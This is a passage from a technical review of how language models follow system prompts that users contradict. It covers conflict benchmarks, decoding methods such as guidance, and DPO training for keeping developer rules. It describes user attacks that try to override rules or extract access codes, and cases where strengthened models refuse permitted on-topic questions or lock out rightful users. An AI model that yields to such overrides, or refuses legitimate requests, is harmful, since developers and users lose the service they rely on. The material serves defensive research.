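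GPT-4o judged the replies, using a list of the relevant instructions for each prompt. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 94% of a sample of 134 replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model | Handwritten | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 59.0 | 64.9 |
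| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 |

The 95% intervals are about ±6 points for the handwritten cases and ±4 points for the distractors. The three Llama models clearly did worse than GPT-4o on the handwritten cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well as GPT-4o on the distractors. Staying on task through a long digression and turning down an off-topic request are evidently different skills.

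The handwritten score measures more than precedence, because it includes cases with no conflict and many failures may come from the banned words. Some cases are odd from a user's point of view. In one, the system prompt tells the model to proofread whatever the user writes, and the user asks for a slogan for a fitness app. The correct reply is a polished version of the user's request, with no slogan.

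### Direct contradictions

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used conflicts that leave no room for interpretation. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The other pairs of rules were:

- English only or French only
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
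- including two given words or avoiding them
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than two.

They combined the six pairs with 100 tasks and ran each pair in both directions, which made 1,200 test cases. Each rule therefore appeared in the system message half the time. A program measured obedience to the system message as the share of replies that satisfied its rule. No reply could satisfy both rules, and a reply that mixed them, such as by giving the text in both languages, satisfied neither.

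The emphasised version in the table adds a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the rule. The last column averages six versions of the test, including some with longer, more realistic prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One rule, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, system rule emphasised | Average over conflict versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
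| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

Lack of ability isn't the main cause, because the two small models followed these rules in more than 80% of replies when nothing contradicted them (first column). Zhang and colleagues found much the same with a wider range of formatting rules. When the user contradicted the system message, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B each scored 14.5%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 14.3%, so the extra parameters didn't help.

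Models also prefer some rules to others, whichever message they are in. Geng and colleagues measured this by putting both rules in the user's message, in both orders:

bias = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of replies that follow each rule. A model that chooses lowercase three times as often as capitals has a bias of 0.5 towards lowercase. Many of the measured biases were larger. All six models preferred lowercase, more sentences and leaving out the given words. They differed on length. Qwen 7B strongly preferred replies of fewer than 50 words and Llama 8B replies of more than 300.

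These preferences can mislead a developer. If the system message asks for very short replies and the user asks for a long one, a short reply from Qwen may reflect its preference for short replies rather than the effect of the system message. Testing the reverse conflict, with the system message asking for the long reply, would show whether the system message has any influence.

The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. Qwen 7B did so in 0.1% of replies and Llama 8B in 15.9%. Of the Llama replies that mentioned it, half followed the user's rule and a fifth followed the system message's. An application therefore can't rely on the model to report that it has dropped a rule.

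Geng and colleagues also argue that social cues influence models more than the system role does. They put both rules in one user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Among replies that followed exactly one rule, Qwen 7B chose the executive's 54% of the time, compared with 14% for the system's rule in the main test. But the executive's title had little effect on Qwen, because they balanced the order and the attributions, so a model that ignored job titles would score 50%. A claim that 90% of experts supported a rule had a larger effect, with Qwen choosing that rule 66% of the time.

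The 14% is the more important result. A model that ignored where a rule came from would also score about 50% in the main test, so Qwen was consistently choosing the rule in the user's message.

### Position or role

One possible reason is that the user's rule came last, next to the task. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated position from role in *Position, Role or Label?* by keeping the wording of each instruction the same and changing how it reached the model. They tested 14 open models on 1,080 scenarios, such as naming a data field when messages ask for different styles of capitalisation. The conflicting instructions came from the developer, the user, a tool or a saved note. Their percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions.

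The position of conflicting instructions explains a lot about which one the models followed. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%. Models in the Qwen3 family usually followed the later message, whoever had sent it.

The models followed the developer's line even less often than its early position would explain. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 8B followed an early line over a later one 16% of the time when the early line came from the user, a tool or a note, but only 7% of the time when it came from the developer. For Qwen3.5 9B, the figures were 19% and 15%.

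Laddha and colleagues also moved the developer's line from the system message to a user message, keeping its label and its place ahead of the conflicting line. Every model then followed it more often in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, by 31 points for Qwen3 8B and 23 for Qwen3.5 9B. But the chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system message, and these may have interfered. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, models followed the line at least as often when it was in the system message, so developers of a plain chat assistant have no clear reason to move it.

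Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how often a model followed the system message's rule when the user's message contradicted it. They compared this with how often the model followed the first of the same two rules when both were in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 points lower with the system message, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 15 points lower. They call such models "anti-hierarchy", but some of the drop may come from splitting the rules between two messages.

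The same test gives the best evidence that a newer small model can do better. Gemma 4 E4B scored 19 points higher with the system message. The smaller Gemma 4 E2B's score barely changed, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 45 points higher.

Size had the opposite effect in some other families. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 followed the developer's early instruction 28% of the time at 0.8B, 31% at 2B, 16% at 4B and 12% at 9B. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested three Qwen models that also take images. Of the three, the largest followed the system message most often when the user's request was compatible with it, and least often when the user rejected it. A model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following the user's latest one, so models seem to need separate training on which instruction takes precedence.

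A comparison of two large models supports this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to rank system messages above user messages, and it followed the developer's early instruction 76% of the time, compared with about 35% for Qwen3.5 122B. Part of that lead comes from leaving out replies in which gpt-oss did nothing, and with those included the figures are 51% and about 30%. The models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap.

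### Telling the model which message comes first

Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt telling three large models to put the system message above everything else. When instructions conflicted, Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose only from 14% to 17%, and GPT-4o's fell.

Wording the rule more strictly had a larger effect. When the system message asked for a translation and the user asked for something else, changing the system message to demand the translation and nothing more raised the average score from 28% to 51%. But stricter wording in the user's message lowered it from 28% to 10%. The models were responding to how forceful each instruction was, and a developer can't control how forcefully users write.

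Numbering instructions by priority works better when the model reasons. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a priority from 1 to 6 and stated that the lower number takes precedence. Qwen3.5 9B followed this rule 73% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, the figures were only 51% and 54%. Even the best models scored below 95% when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures.

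Sending the developer's rule after the user's message also raised compliance on Qwen3, by 20 to 48 points, but only 3 of the 10 combinations of model size and reasoning mode followed the rule in most conflicts. Qwen3.5's template rejects a system message after the user's message, so an application would have to put the rule inside a user message.

### Disagreements the user should win

Zhang and colleagues argue that the developer's instruction should take priority because the developer is responsible for the service. A translation assistant should translate a question about an election rather than answer it, and a shop may not want its assistant to discuss competitors. They count even a request for clarification as a failure, because it gives the user's instruction equal weight. This standard makes sense for instructions that define the scope of a service or set an output format that other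 software has to read.

Giving the system message precedence makes less sense for language, length or tone. In the test by Geng and colleagues, a reply in French to a user who asked for French is a failure if the system message said English only. That is the right way to measure precedence, but a hotel would often be pleased if its assistant answered in French, even if someone had written "reply in English" in the prompt without thinking of foreign guests. The low scores show that small models don't keep the developer's rule, but breaking it would sometimes do no harm.

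A developer can sort the rules by asking who would be worse off if the user overrode them. The delivery company's instruction to keep replies short is for the customer's convenience, so a customer who wants a full explanation of customs charges should get one. The customer shouldn't be able to override a rule against promising refunds, which protects the company, or a rule against giving out another customer's address, which protects someone who isn't in the conversation.

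Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could resist every harmful instruction by ignoring everything in lower-ranked messages, but it would then be much worse at following instructions. To prevent this, they included harmless requests in the training data. Their models still sometimes ignored or refused such requests.

The system prompt can say which rules are flexible, for example "Keep replies under 80 words unless the customer asks for more detail". A request for more detail then no longer contradicts the rule. None of these experiments tested that wording, but it carries little risk with a small model that would probably have followed the customer's request anyway.

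Firm rules are harder to handle, and the application should enforce them itself where it can. For example, a model without access to other customers' addresses can't reveal them. For the remaining rules, the developer should test messages that contradict them in ordinary language and messages that ask for a permitted change, and score the two sets separately.

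## Strengthening a system prompt at generation time

A developer who runs an open model can give a system prompt more influence without rewording it or changing the model's parameters. The software that generates the reply has access to the model's activations and its probabilities for every possible next token, and several methods use these to strengthen the prompt's effect. Most of them amplify an effect the prompt already has, so how well they work depends partly on the size of that effect.

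### What a system prompt changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes an altered list to the next. Usama and Chang (2026) measured how many layers a system prompt affects in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They ran 100 queries through 17 models with each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt, then compared the activations layer by layer. Their similarity score compares the pattern of relationships among the tokens, and ranges from 0 for patterns with nothing in common to 1 for identical patterns. They counted a layer as changed if its average similarity fell below 0.95. Comparisons under an identical prompt averaged 0.997, so 0.95 is well below what noise would produce.

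| Model (all 2024 or early 2025) | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.1% |

Model family matters at least as much as size here. Within Qwen2.5, the share grows up to 14 billion parameters and then levels off near 20%, less than half the share in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With a cut-off of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the percentages for models up to 14B would range from 10% to 82%, though the ranking would hardly change. The families also use different chat templates, which may account for some of the differences.

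Usama and Chang found that models with more changed layers gave more varied replies under different prompts. Those replies can still be wrong, so a high share of changed layers doesn't mean that a model obeys its system prompt. The changed layers do affect the output, however. On ten coding tasks, Usama and Chang overwrote the activations in the five most-changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the amount of code in the reply more than overwriting the five least-changed layers did. The exception was SmolLM2, which has very few changed layers.

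The effect also depended heavily on the kind of prompt. On average across the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that set a persona changed 50% of layers, and prompts that set an output format changed 45%. Prompts that named a profession, such as a cardiologist or a chef, changed 26%. Safety prompts changed only 7%, barely more than near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI" (5%). Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations at any layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models register a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, and that this is why users get around such instructions so easily.

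A more ordinary explanation is that the 100 queries were general ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing. An instruction to answer in iambic pentameter applies to all of them, but an instruction to refuse requests about hacking applies to few or none. A model that followed the safety rule perfectly would therefore show very little change on these queries.

One of the four "safety" prompts told the model that it had no restrictions, yet it affected the layers in almost exactly the same pattern as the three restrictive ones. The researchers take this as a sign that both kinds of instruction use the same pathway, but one would also expect this result if neither kind had much bearing on the queries. A proper test of their conclusion would need harmful and borderline requests. In the Harvard experiment on safety prompts, every prompt greatly increased how often an 8B model refused harmful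 requests, so these prompts can have a large effect when they apply.

### Amplifying the difference the prompt makes

Classifier-free guidance, a method borrowed from image generators, runs the model twice for every token. One run has the system prompt and the other doesn't, but both have the same user message and the same reply so far. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

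log p′ = log p(without) + γ [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Here p(with) and p(without) are a token's probabilities with and without the system prompt, and γ sets the strength of the prompt's effect. At γ = 1 the formula gives p(with). Above 1, it favours tokens that the prompt made more likely. The results must be rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose the system prompt is "Answer only in French" and, for simplicity, only two words could come next, one French and one English. The French word has a probability of 40% with the prompt and 5% without it. At γ = 1.5, its score is 0.40^1.5 / 0.05^0.5, or 1.13, and the English word's score is 0.60^1.5 / 0.95^0.5, or 0.48. After rescaling, the French word has a probability of about 70%. At γ = 2, its probability would be 89%. Guidance would have no effect if the two words had the same probabilities with and without the prompt.

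Exaggerating the prompt's effect can also make nonsense more likely. A stray token might have a probability of one in a thousand with the prompt and one in a million without it. Its score at γ = 2 would be 1, compared with 3.2 for the French word and 0.38 for the English one, so the software would pick it more than a fifth of the time. To prevent this, Mu and colleagues add a plausibility cut-off, which rules out any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token when the prompt is present. Here the English word is the top token, at 60%, so the cut-off rules out anything below 6%, including the stray token. They found the cut-off gave modest gains.

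The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores, in percent, at three strengths. The scores at γ = 1 differ slightly from those given earlier for the same model, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Test | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| RealGuardrails handwritten cases | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 |

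The first two gains are clearly real, and a strength of only 1.2 raised System-IFEval to 75.3. The other two are small enough that chance could explain them. In TensorTrust, the system prompt tells the model to grant access only to someone who gives the right code, and human players wrote the attacks. On S-RULES, another test in which users try to get the model to break its rules, guidance changed the score by less than two points at every strength.

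Guidance helped most when the model had drifted off task or neglected a rule the user had not challenged. It helped much less when the user was working against the system prompt, and it added little to a version of Llama that Mu and colleagues had already trained with DPO to follow system prompts.

### When amplification goes too far

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind IFEval++, use nearly the same method in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* and call it contrastive decoding. For the second run, they replace the system prompt with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" instead of removing it. Their strengths of 1 and 2 correspond to γ = 2 and γ = 3 in the formula above.

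With IFEval's rules in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's strict accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.3% at γ = 2, then dropped to 76.7% at γ = 3. Qwen2.5 7B gained only about one point at γ = 2 and fell below its starting score at γ = 3.

The small gain for Qwen depended on wording. When the same rules were worded in four other ways, guidance at γ = 2 added between 4 and 12 points. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five wordings from about 7 points to under 4. That could help a developer who can't test many versions of a prompt.

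The side effects are easiest to see on OffTopicEval, where the system prompt restricts the model to one subject. For example, a medical assistant should answer medical questions and decline to explain quantum mechanics. Some off-topic questions are disguised as on-topic ones. The figures are percentages.

| Model and second prompt | γ | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
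|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guidance | 1 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default prompt | 2 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default prompt | 3 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, negative prompt | 4 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no guidance | 1 | 53.3 | 65.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, default prompt | 3 | 25.1 | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, negative prompt | 4 | 78.4 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

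In Dong and colleagues' results, both of these models accepted fewer on-topic questions as guidance grew stronger, although the paper says the models went on accepting them. At γ = 3, Llama refused four in five off-topic questions, but also more than half of the on-topic ones.

The negative prompt largely solves that problem for Llama. It describes the unwanted behaviour, with a sentence such as "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". With this prompt in the second run, Llama refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of on-topic ones, but it refused hardly any of the disguised questions. Qwen started out refusing too much, and the negative prompt made it more willing to answer both on-topic and off-topic questions. The choice of second prompt therefore matters as much as the strength, because it determines which difference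 the software amplifies.

Strong guidance can also make a model less capable. In another test, the system prompt told the model to act as a student who was either good or bad at mathematics. Without guidance, Qwen2.5 7B solved 88% of the problems as the bad student, almost matching its score as the good student. At γ = 3 that fell to 30%, as intended. But Llama's score as the good student also fell, from 83.5% to 65.5%. The researchers recommend starting at γ = 1.5 to 2 and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt. Given the results for on-topic questions, even γ = 2 needs testing on requests that the prompt allows.

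### Adding a trained scorer

Guidance measures how the system prompt changes a token's probability, but not whether the token would satisfy the prompt. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) adds a small network that estimates this directly. The network takes in the model's internal representation of the system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far, and scores possible next tokens by how well they would continue a reply that follows the system prompt.

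To train the scorer, they used about 65,000 pairs of replies, each pair written for the same system prompt and question, with one reply following the prompt better than the other. The language model itself stayed unchanged. During generation, the software takes the ten likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest total:

total = s(with) + 0.05 × r + 2 × [s(with) − s(neutral)]

The s terms are the model's raw scores for a token with the real system prompt and with a neutral one, before they are converted to probabilities. The scorer supplies r. The last term is again guidance, at a strength equivalent to γ = 3.

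The table gives scores before and after strengthening the system prompt. Multifaceted-Bench uses system prompts that describe a user's values and preferences, and a model judge rates each reply from 1 to 5. The IFEval column gives the percentage of responses that follow all their instructions under strict scoring.

| Model | Multifaceted-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.25 → 3.95 | 31.5 → 41.2 |
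| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 → 4.23 | 62.3 → 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 → 4.32 | 65.3 → 71.2 |

The smallest model, at 1.5B, gained the most from SyRuP and scored slightly higher on Multifaceted-Bench than the 8B model without it. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the training pairs come from the same data collection as the benchmark. IFEval is the fairer test, and the 1.5B model still broke a rule in most of its replies there.

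On the 1.5B model, guidance alone did better on Multifaceted-Bench (3.68) than the scorer alone (3.43), and the two together did better than either.

Kim and colleagues also tested the 1.5B model on IHEval's conflicts between system and user messages. Compliance with the system message rose from 12% to 24% in single-turn conversations and from 6% to 25% in longer ones. OPAD, an earlier method that also contrasts two sets of probabilities, left compliance in the longer conversations at 6%. The 1.5B model's results are better than the Llama results would suggest for contradictions, though it still failed to follow the system message about three-quarters of the time.

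The scorer works only with the model it was trained for, so a developer who switches models has to train another.

### Directing more attention to the prompt

Attention is the step in each layer that draws information from earlier tokens. For each new token, the model assigns a weight to every token before it, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a 100-token system prompt would get half of the total after 100 tokens of conversation and 5% after 1,900.

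Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that a prompt's influence fades as the text grows, even though real models don't spread their attention evenly. Xiang tested five trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, placing two different prompts before the same human-written text and measuring how far apart each model's activations were at later points in the text. Beyond the first layers, the gap shrank by roughly a third each time the distance from the prompt doubled, at much the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or differed by one word. If the same is true of instructions, wording a rule more forcefully might strengthen its initial effect without making it last longer.

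The fixed text leaves out the effect of a model's own earlier replies, which can reinforce an instruction in real conversations. If a model has begun to answer in French, its French replies become part of the input and make it more likely to continue in French, even as the instruction's influence weakens. An instruction to mention a refund policy whenever a customer asks about returns isn't reinforced this way if no customer has asked yet.

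An attention boost counteracts the fading by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores before the model turns them into weights. In the example with evenly spread attention, a bonus that quadruples the weight on each prompt token would raise the prompt's share after 1,900 tokens from 5% to about 17%.

Xiang tested a mild bonus that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It improved compliance with instructions and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. But the model also began to echo the instruction in its replies, which would be a nuisance in most products and a serious problem if the system prompt were confidential. In multi-turn conversations, the bonus showed a consistent trend towards better compliance, which is weaker evidence than a clear improvement. A constant bonus of the same average size did just as well, so the logarithmic growth seems unnecessary.

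Mu and colleagues had less success with split-softmax, an earlier method that also increases attention to the system prompt. They tried several configurations, including some that changed only certain middle layers, and saw little improvement from any. The two studies used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell which result would hold for a given application. Repeating the rules near the end of the input addresses the same problem and works through any interface, so it is easier to try first.

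### Having the model check its own reply

In double-checking, the application sends the finished reply back to the model with an instruction to edit it to follow the system prompt better, then shows the user the edited version. This method needs no access to the model's internals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Mu and colleagues found that this raised the score on the RealGuardrails distractors from 62% to 70% and on System-IFEval from 66% to 70%. It lowered scores by about four points on each of the two tests in which users try to defeat the rules. Apart from the distractor gain, these differences are close to what chance could produce.

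The System-IFEval gain was about seven points under the loose check instead of four, probably because some edited replies opened with a line such as "Here is the revised version". A developer can remove such a line with a little code, or ask the model to put the edited text between fixed markers.

Editing also damaged replies that had been fine. On the S-RULES cases where the user didn't challenge the rules, the share of replies that avoided forbidden behaviour fell from 99% to 91%. A model that can't reliably follow a rule also can't reliably judge whether it has followed it. If a program can check the rule, it is safer to run the program first and send only the failing replies back for editing.

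### Guaranteeing the form of a reply

Constrained decoding is the only method here that guarantees the format of a reply. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every token the format doesn't allow to zero. Suppose the reply must be a single digit from 0 to 5, and the model gives "The" 80%, "4" 12% and "3" 8%. The software removes "The" and rescales the rest, so "4" gets 60% and "3" gets 40%. Edge's schemas, mentioned at the start, are meant to constrain replies in this way.

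The guarantee covers form, not content. The model in this example will produce a valid rating even if it has misread the review, or if the user's message contained no review. A schema for a support assistant can require a field called "refund_allowed" to be true or false, but it can't make the answer match the shop's policy. It also can't enforce a guideline about tone or a rule to answer in French. The output can still be invalid if the reply reaches its length limit before a required closing bracket.

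The method matters because small models often get the content right and the format wrong. A 2026 experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in valid JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the required fields. Without a system prompt, the models solved up to 85% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, but none of the answers counted, which is unsurprising if nothing had told the models to use JSON. Even with a short handwritten prompt requesting JSON, some models scored 0%, including the much larger GPT-4o, which consistently wrapped its JSON in the markup for a code block.

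GPT-4o scored 0%, but a line of code that strips the wrapper would probably have fixed most of its answers. Looking at a few failed replies before choosing a remedy can save a lot of work.

Constrained decoding fixed the syntax in this experiment, but it made generation 3.6 to 8.2 times slower and substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics in several settings. Accuracy probably fell partly because a strict format can force a model to give an answer before it has written out its working. A schema can avoid this by placing a field for the working before the answer field. The slowdown probably depends a good deal on the software, so it is worth measuring before ruling the method out.

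A better system prompt helped small models give correct answers in valid JSON with almost no delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model, repeatedly rewrote the prompt for each small model based on the results. With the final prompts, the small models gave correct answers in valid JSON for 84% to 87% of the GSM8K problems and 34% to 40% of the problems in MATH, a harder set. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts, the GSM8K average dropped to 61% and results varied widely between runs. The developer pays for the large model only while preparing the prompt, and the small model can then run on its own.

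### What the methods cost

Kim and colleagues timed several methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The other overheads in the table come from the JSON experiment or follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Time compared with ordinary generation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance or contrastive decoding | 2.0 times | Access to token probabilities |
| SyRuP's scorer alone | 1.04 times | A scorer trained for the model |
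| SyRuP in full | 2.2 times | Both of the above |
| Attention boost | Probably little more | Access to the model's attention scores |
| Double-checking | At least 2 times if the edited reply is as long as the first | A second request |
| Constrained decoding | 3.6 to 8.2 times in one experiment | A format the software can enforce |

Ordinary generation took about 24 milliseconds per token in this test, so a 200-token reply would take about 5 seconds, or 10 with guidance. Memory use hardly changed, because both runs share one copy of the model. On a phone or laptop, the doubled computation will also use more power. With double-checking, the user can't start reading until the model has finished the first draft and begun the second.

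When a program can check the rules, retrying failed replies often takes less compute than guidance. Llama 3.1 8B followed every rule in about two-thirds of its System-IFEval replies without help. An application that allowed one retry would need it for the remaining third, so it would use about 1.3 times the compute of a single reply on average. Guidance doubles the compute for every reply, including those that would have passed without it. Retrying helps less if the model fails repeatedly on the same request, and in that case using guidance only on the second attempt is a reasonable compromise.

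Guidance makes more sense for instructions that no program can check, such as staying on the subject through a long digression, where Llama gained about 15 points. It isn't a good way to protect a secret or prevent a damaging action, because users who tried to break the rules still succeeded too often.

Some changes to the prompt require no extra computation, but they still need testing. On the 1.5B model, enclosing the system prompt in asterisks raised the Multifaceted-Bench score from 3.25 to 3.56, about as much as some of the slower methods did, but lowered the IFEval score by three points. Adding worked examples lowered the 3B Llama's IFEval score from 62% to 49%, even though examples had helped 8B models follow the kinds of rules the examples covered.

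## Which training data teaches a small model to follow a system prompt

Training produces the system prompt's effect, which most generation-time methods amplify. A model learns to use the system prompt only if the right response in its training examples depends on that prompt. With suitable examples, a 3-billion-parameter model can follow system prompts better than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter one.

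### Examples that depend on the system message

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the example response more likely. If the system message doesn't help predict the response, the model can fit the examples just as well without using it.

Training on generic system messages may not teach a model to follow them. SlimOrca, a public collection of training conversations, uses messages such as "You must generate a detailed and long answer". A model can fit these examples by writing long answers to everything, regardless of the system message.

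Mu and colleagues built examples in which the system message changes the answer. One system message forbids answering any question related to food. When a user asks for tips on hosting a dinner party, the example response declines. Without the system message, the right response would normally be to give tips, so the model can't predict the refusal from the user's message alone. In another example with the same system message, a user asks about tourist attractions in New York and gets a full answer. Such examples stop the model from learning to refuse everything whenever the system message contains a prohibition.

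The collection starts with 1,850 system prompts that people wrote for custom assistants. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the guardrails, then wrote roughly five user messages that fit the prompt and five that conflict with it. In one prompt, the model plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who can only quack and describe his own actions. The user asks Carlos where to find food in a message that fits this prompt, and orders him to speak English and reveal his true identity in one that conflicts with it.

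GPT-4o wrote the responses to all 18,497 messages. It passed only 65% of the handwritten RealGuardrails cases, so some of these training responses probably violate their system prompts.

### Better examples, then preference pairs

Mu and colleagues combined their own examples with seven other collections, for a total of about 151,000 examples. Nearly half come from collections with specific system prompts, including detailed personas and attempts to trick the model. The rest include ordinary conversations, refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 SlimOrca examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of examples from SlimOrca alone.

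They then applied DPO with about 30,000 pairs of responses from three sources:

- **9,968 pairs from their own prompts.** GPT-4o wrote the chosen response. The rejected one is the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B, a small model that breaks system prompts more often.
- **10,000 pairs with different system prompts.** The rejected response answers the same question but follows another system prompt.
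- **10,000 pairs with checkable rules.** The rejected response answers a version of the request with looser rules.

In a preference pair built from different system prompts, the system message might describe the user as a beginner, and the user might ask why bread rises. The chosen response explains that yeast eats sugar and gives off bubbles of gas. The rejected response discusses fermentation and gluten networks because it was written for a system message that described the user as a food scientist. Both responses answer the question well, so the model has to use the system message to tell which is better.

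In one pair from their own prompts, the system message tells the model to respond as the investor Paul Graham, and the user asks whether he has tried psychedelic drugs to boost creativity. The chosen response is written as Graham and declines to discuss personal use. The rejected one opens with "While I am an AI". The two responses otherwise give similar advice.

DPO trains on each pair by reducing this loss:

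loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(c)/p₀(c) ) − log( p(r)/p₀(r) ) ] )

Here p(c) and p(r) are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and p₀ is the corresponding probability from a copy of the model frozen before DPO began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

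At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen response four times as likely as before and the rejected one a quarter as likely. With β at 0.5, σ returns 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Further changes in the same direction reduce the loss by less and less.

The table shows percentage scores for four models that had only been pretrained before this training. Each cell lists the score after training on generic examples, after training on the better examples instead, and after adding DPO to the better examples.

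| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails handwritten | 39 → 46 → 65 | 26 → 38 → 57 | 25 → 31 → 46 | 22 → 36 → 57 |
| RealGuardrails distractors | 21 → 25 → 67 | 22 → 32 → 74 | 20 → 26 → 49 | 18 → 27 → 52 |
| System-IFEval | 52 → 59 → 78 | 51 → 54 → 69 | 35 → 45 → 65 | 39 → 40 → 69 |
| S-RULES | 63 → 73 → 73 | 44 → 64 → 63 | 48 → 77 → 70 | 57 → 65 → 67 |
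| TensorTrust | 66 → 73 → 77 | 49 → 64 → 55 | 53 → 64 → 69 | 59 → 65 → 75 |

Mu and colleagues describe the gains from better examples as modest and those from DPO as large, which is true of the first three tests. For the 7B and 8B models, better examples added 6 to 8 points on average, and DPO added another 18 on the handwritten cases, 36 on the distractors and 18 on System-IFEval.

The last two tests, in which users try to defeat the rules, show the opposite pattern. Better supervised examples added an average of 20 points on S-RULES and 11 on TensorTrust, while DPO had little effect or lowered the score in half the cases. This is probably because the supervised examples include 12,541 conversations about tricking the model and the preference data has no equivalent.

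DPO helped the 3B model at least as much as it helped the larger models. It added 21 points on the handwritten cases, 26 on the distractors and 29 on System-IFEval, where better examples alone had made almost no difference.

After DPO, the 3B model scored 10 points higher on TensorTrust and resisted many more attacks, but it let in only 66% of users with the right access code, down from 92%. For Qwen2.5 7B, that share fell from 85% to 49%, and the model also revealed the code more often. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore count wrongful refusals separately.

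Much of the gain from the better set of supervised examples seems to be specific to system messages, although the two sets also differ in other ways that could have improved instruction following in general. The evidence is one comparison on Llama 3 8B. When Mu and colleagues put IFEval's rules in the system message, the better examples raised the score by about 9 points. With the same rules in the user's message, they raised it by only about 3.

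### Training a model that is already tuned

Most developers start with a model that its maker has already tuned. Further supervised training can make such a model worse at some things, even when the training examples are good.

| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | System-IFEval | S-RULES | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as released | 47 | 62 | 66 | 55 | 56 |
| With supervised examples | 51 | 29 | 64 | 79 | 77 |
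| With DPO | 72 | 83 | 77 | 58 | 47 |
| With both | 67 | 81 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B as released | 38 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 58 |
| With supervised examples | 46 | 38 | 56 | 68 | 65 |
| With both | 66 | 72 | 78 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 64 | 48 | 77 | 80 | 72 |

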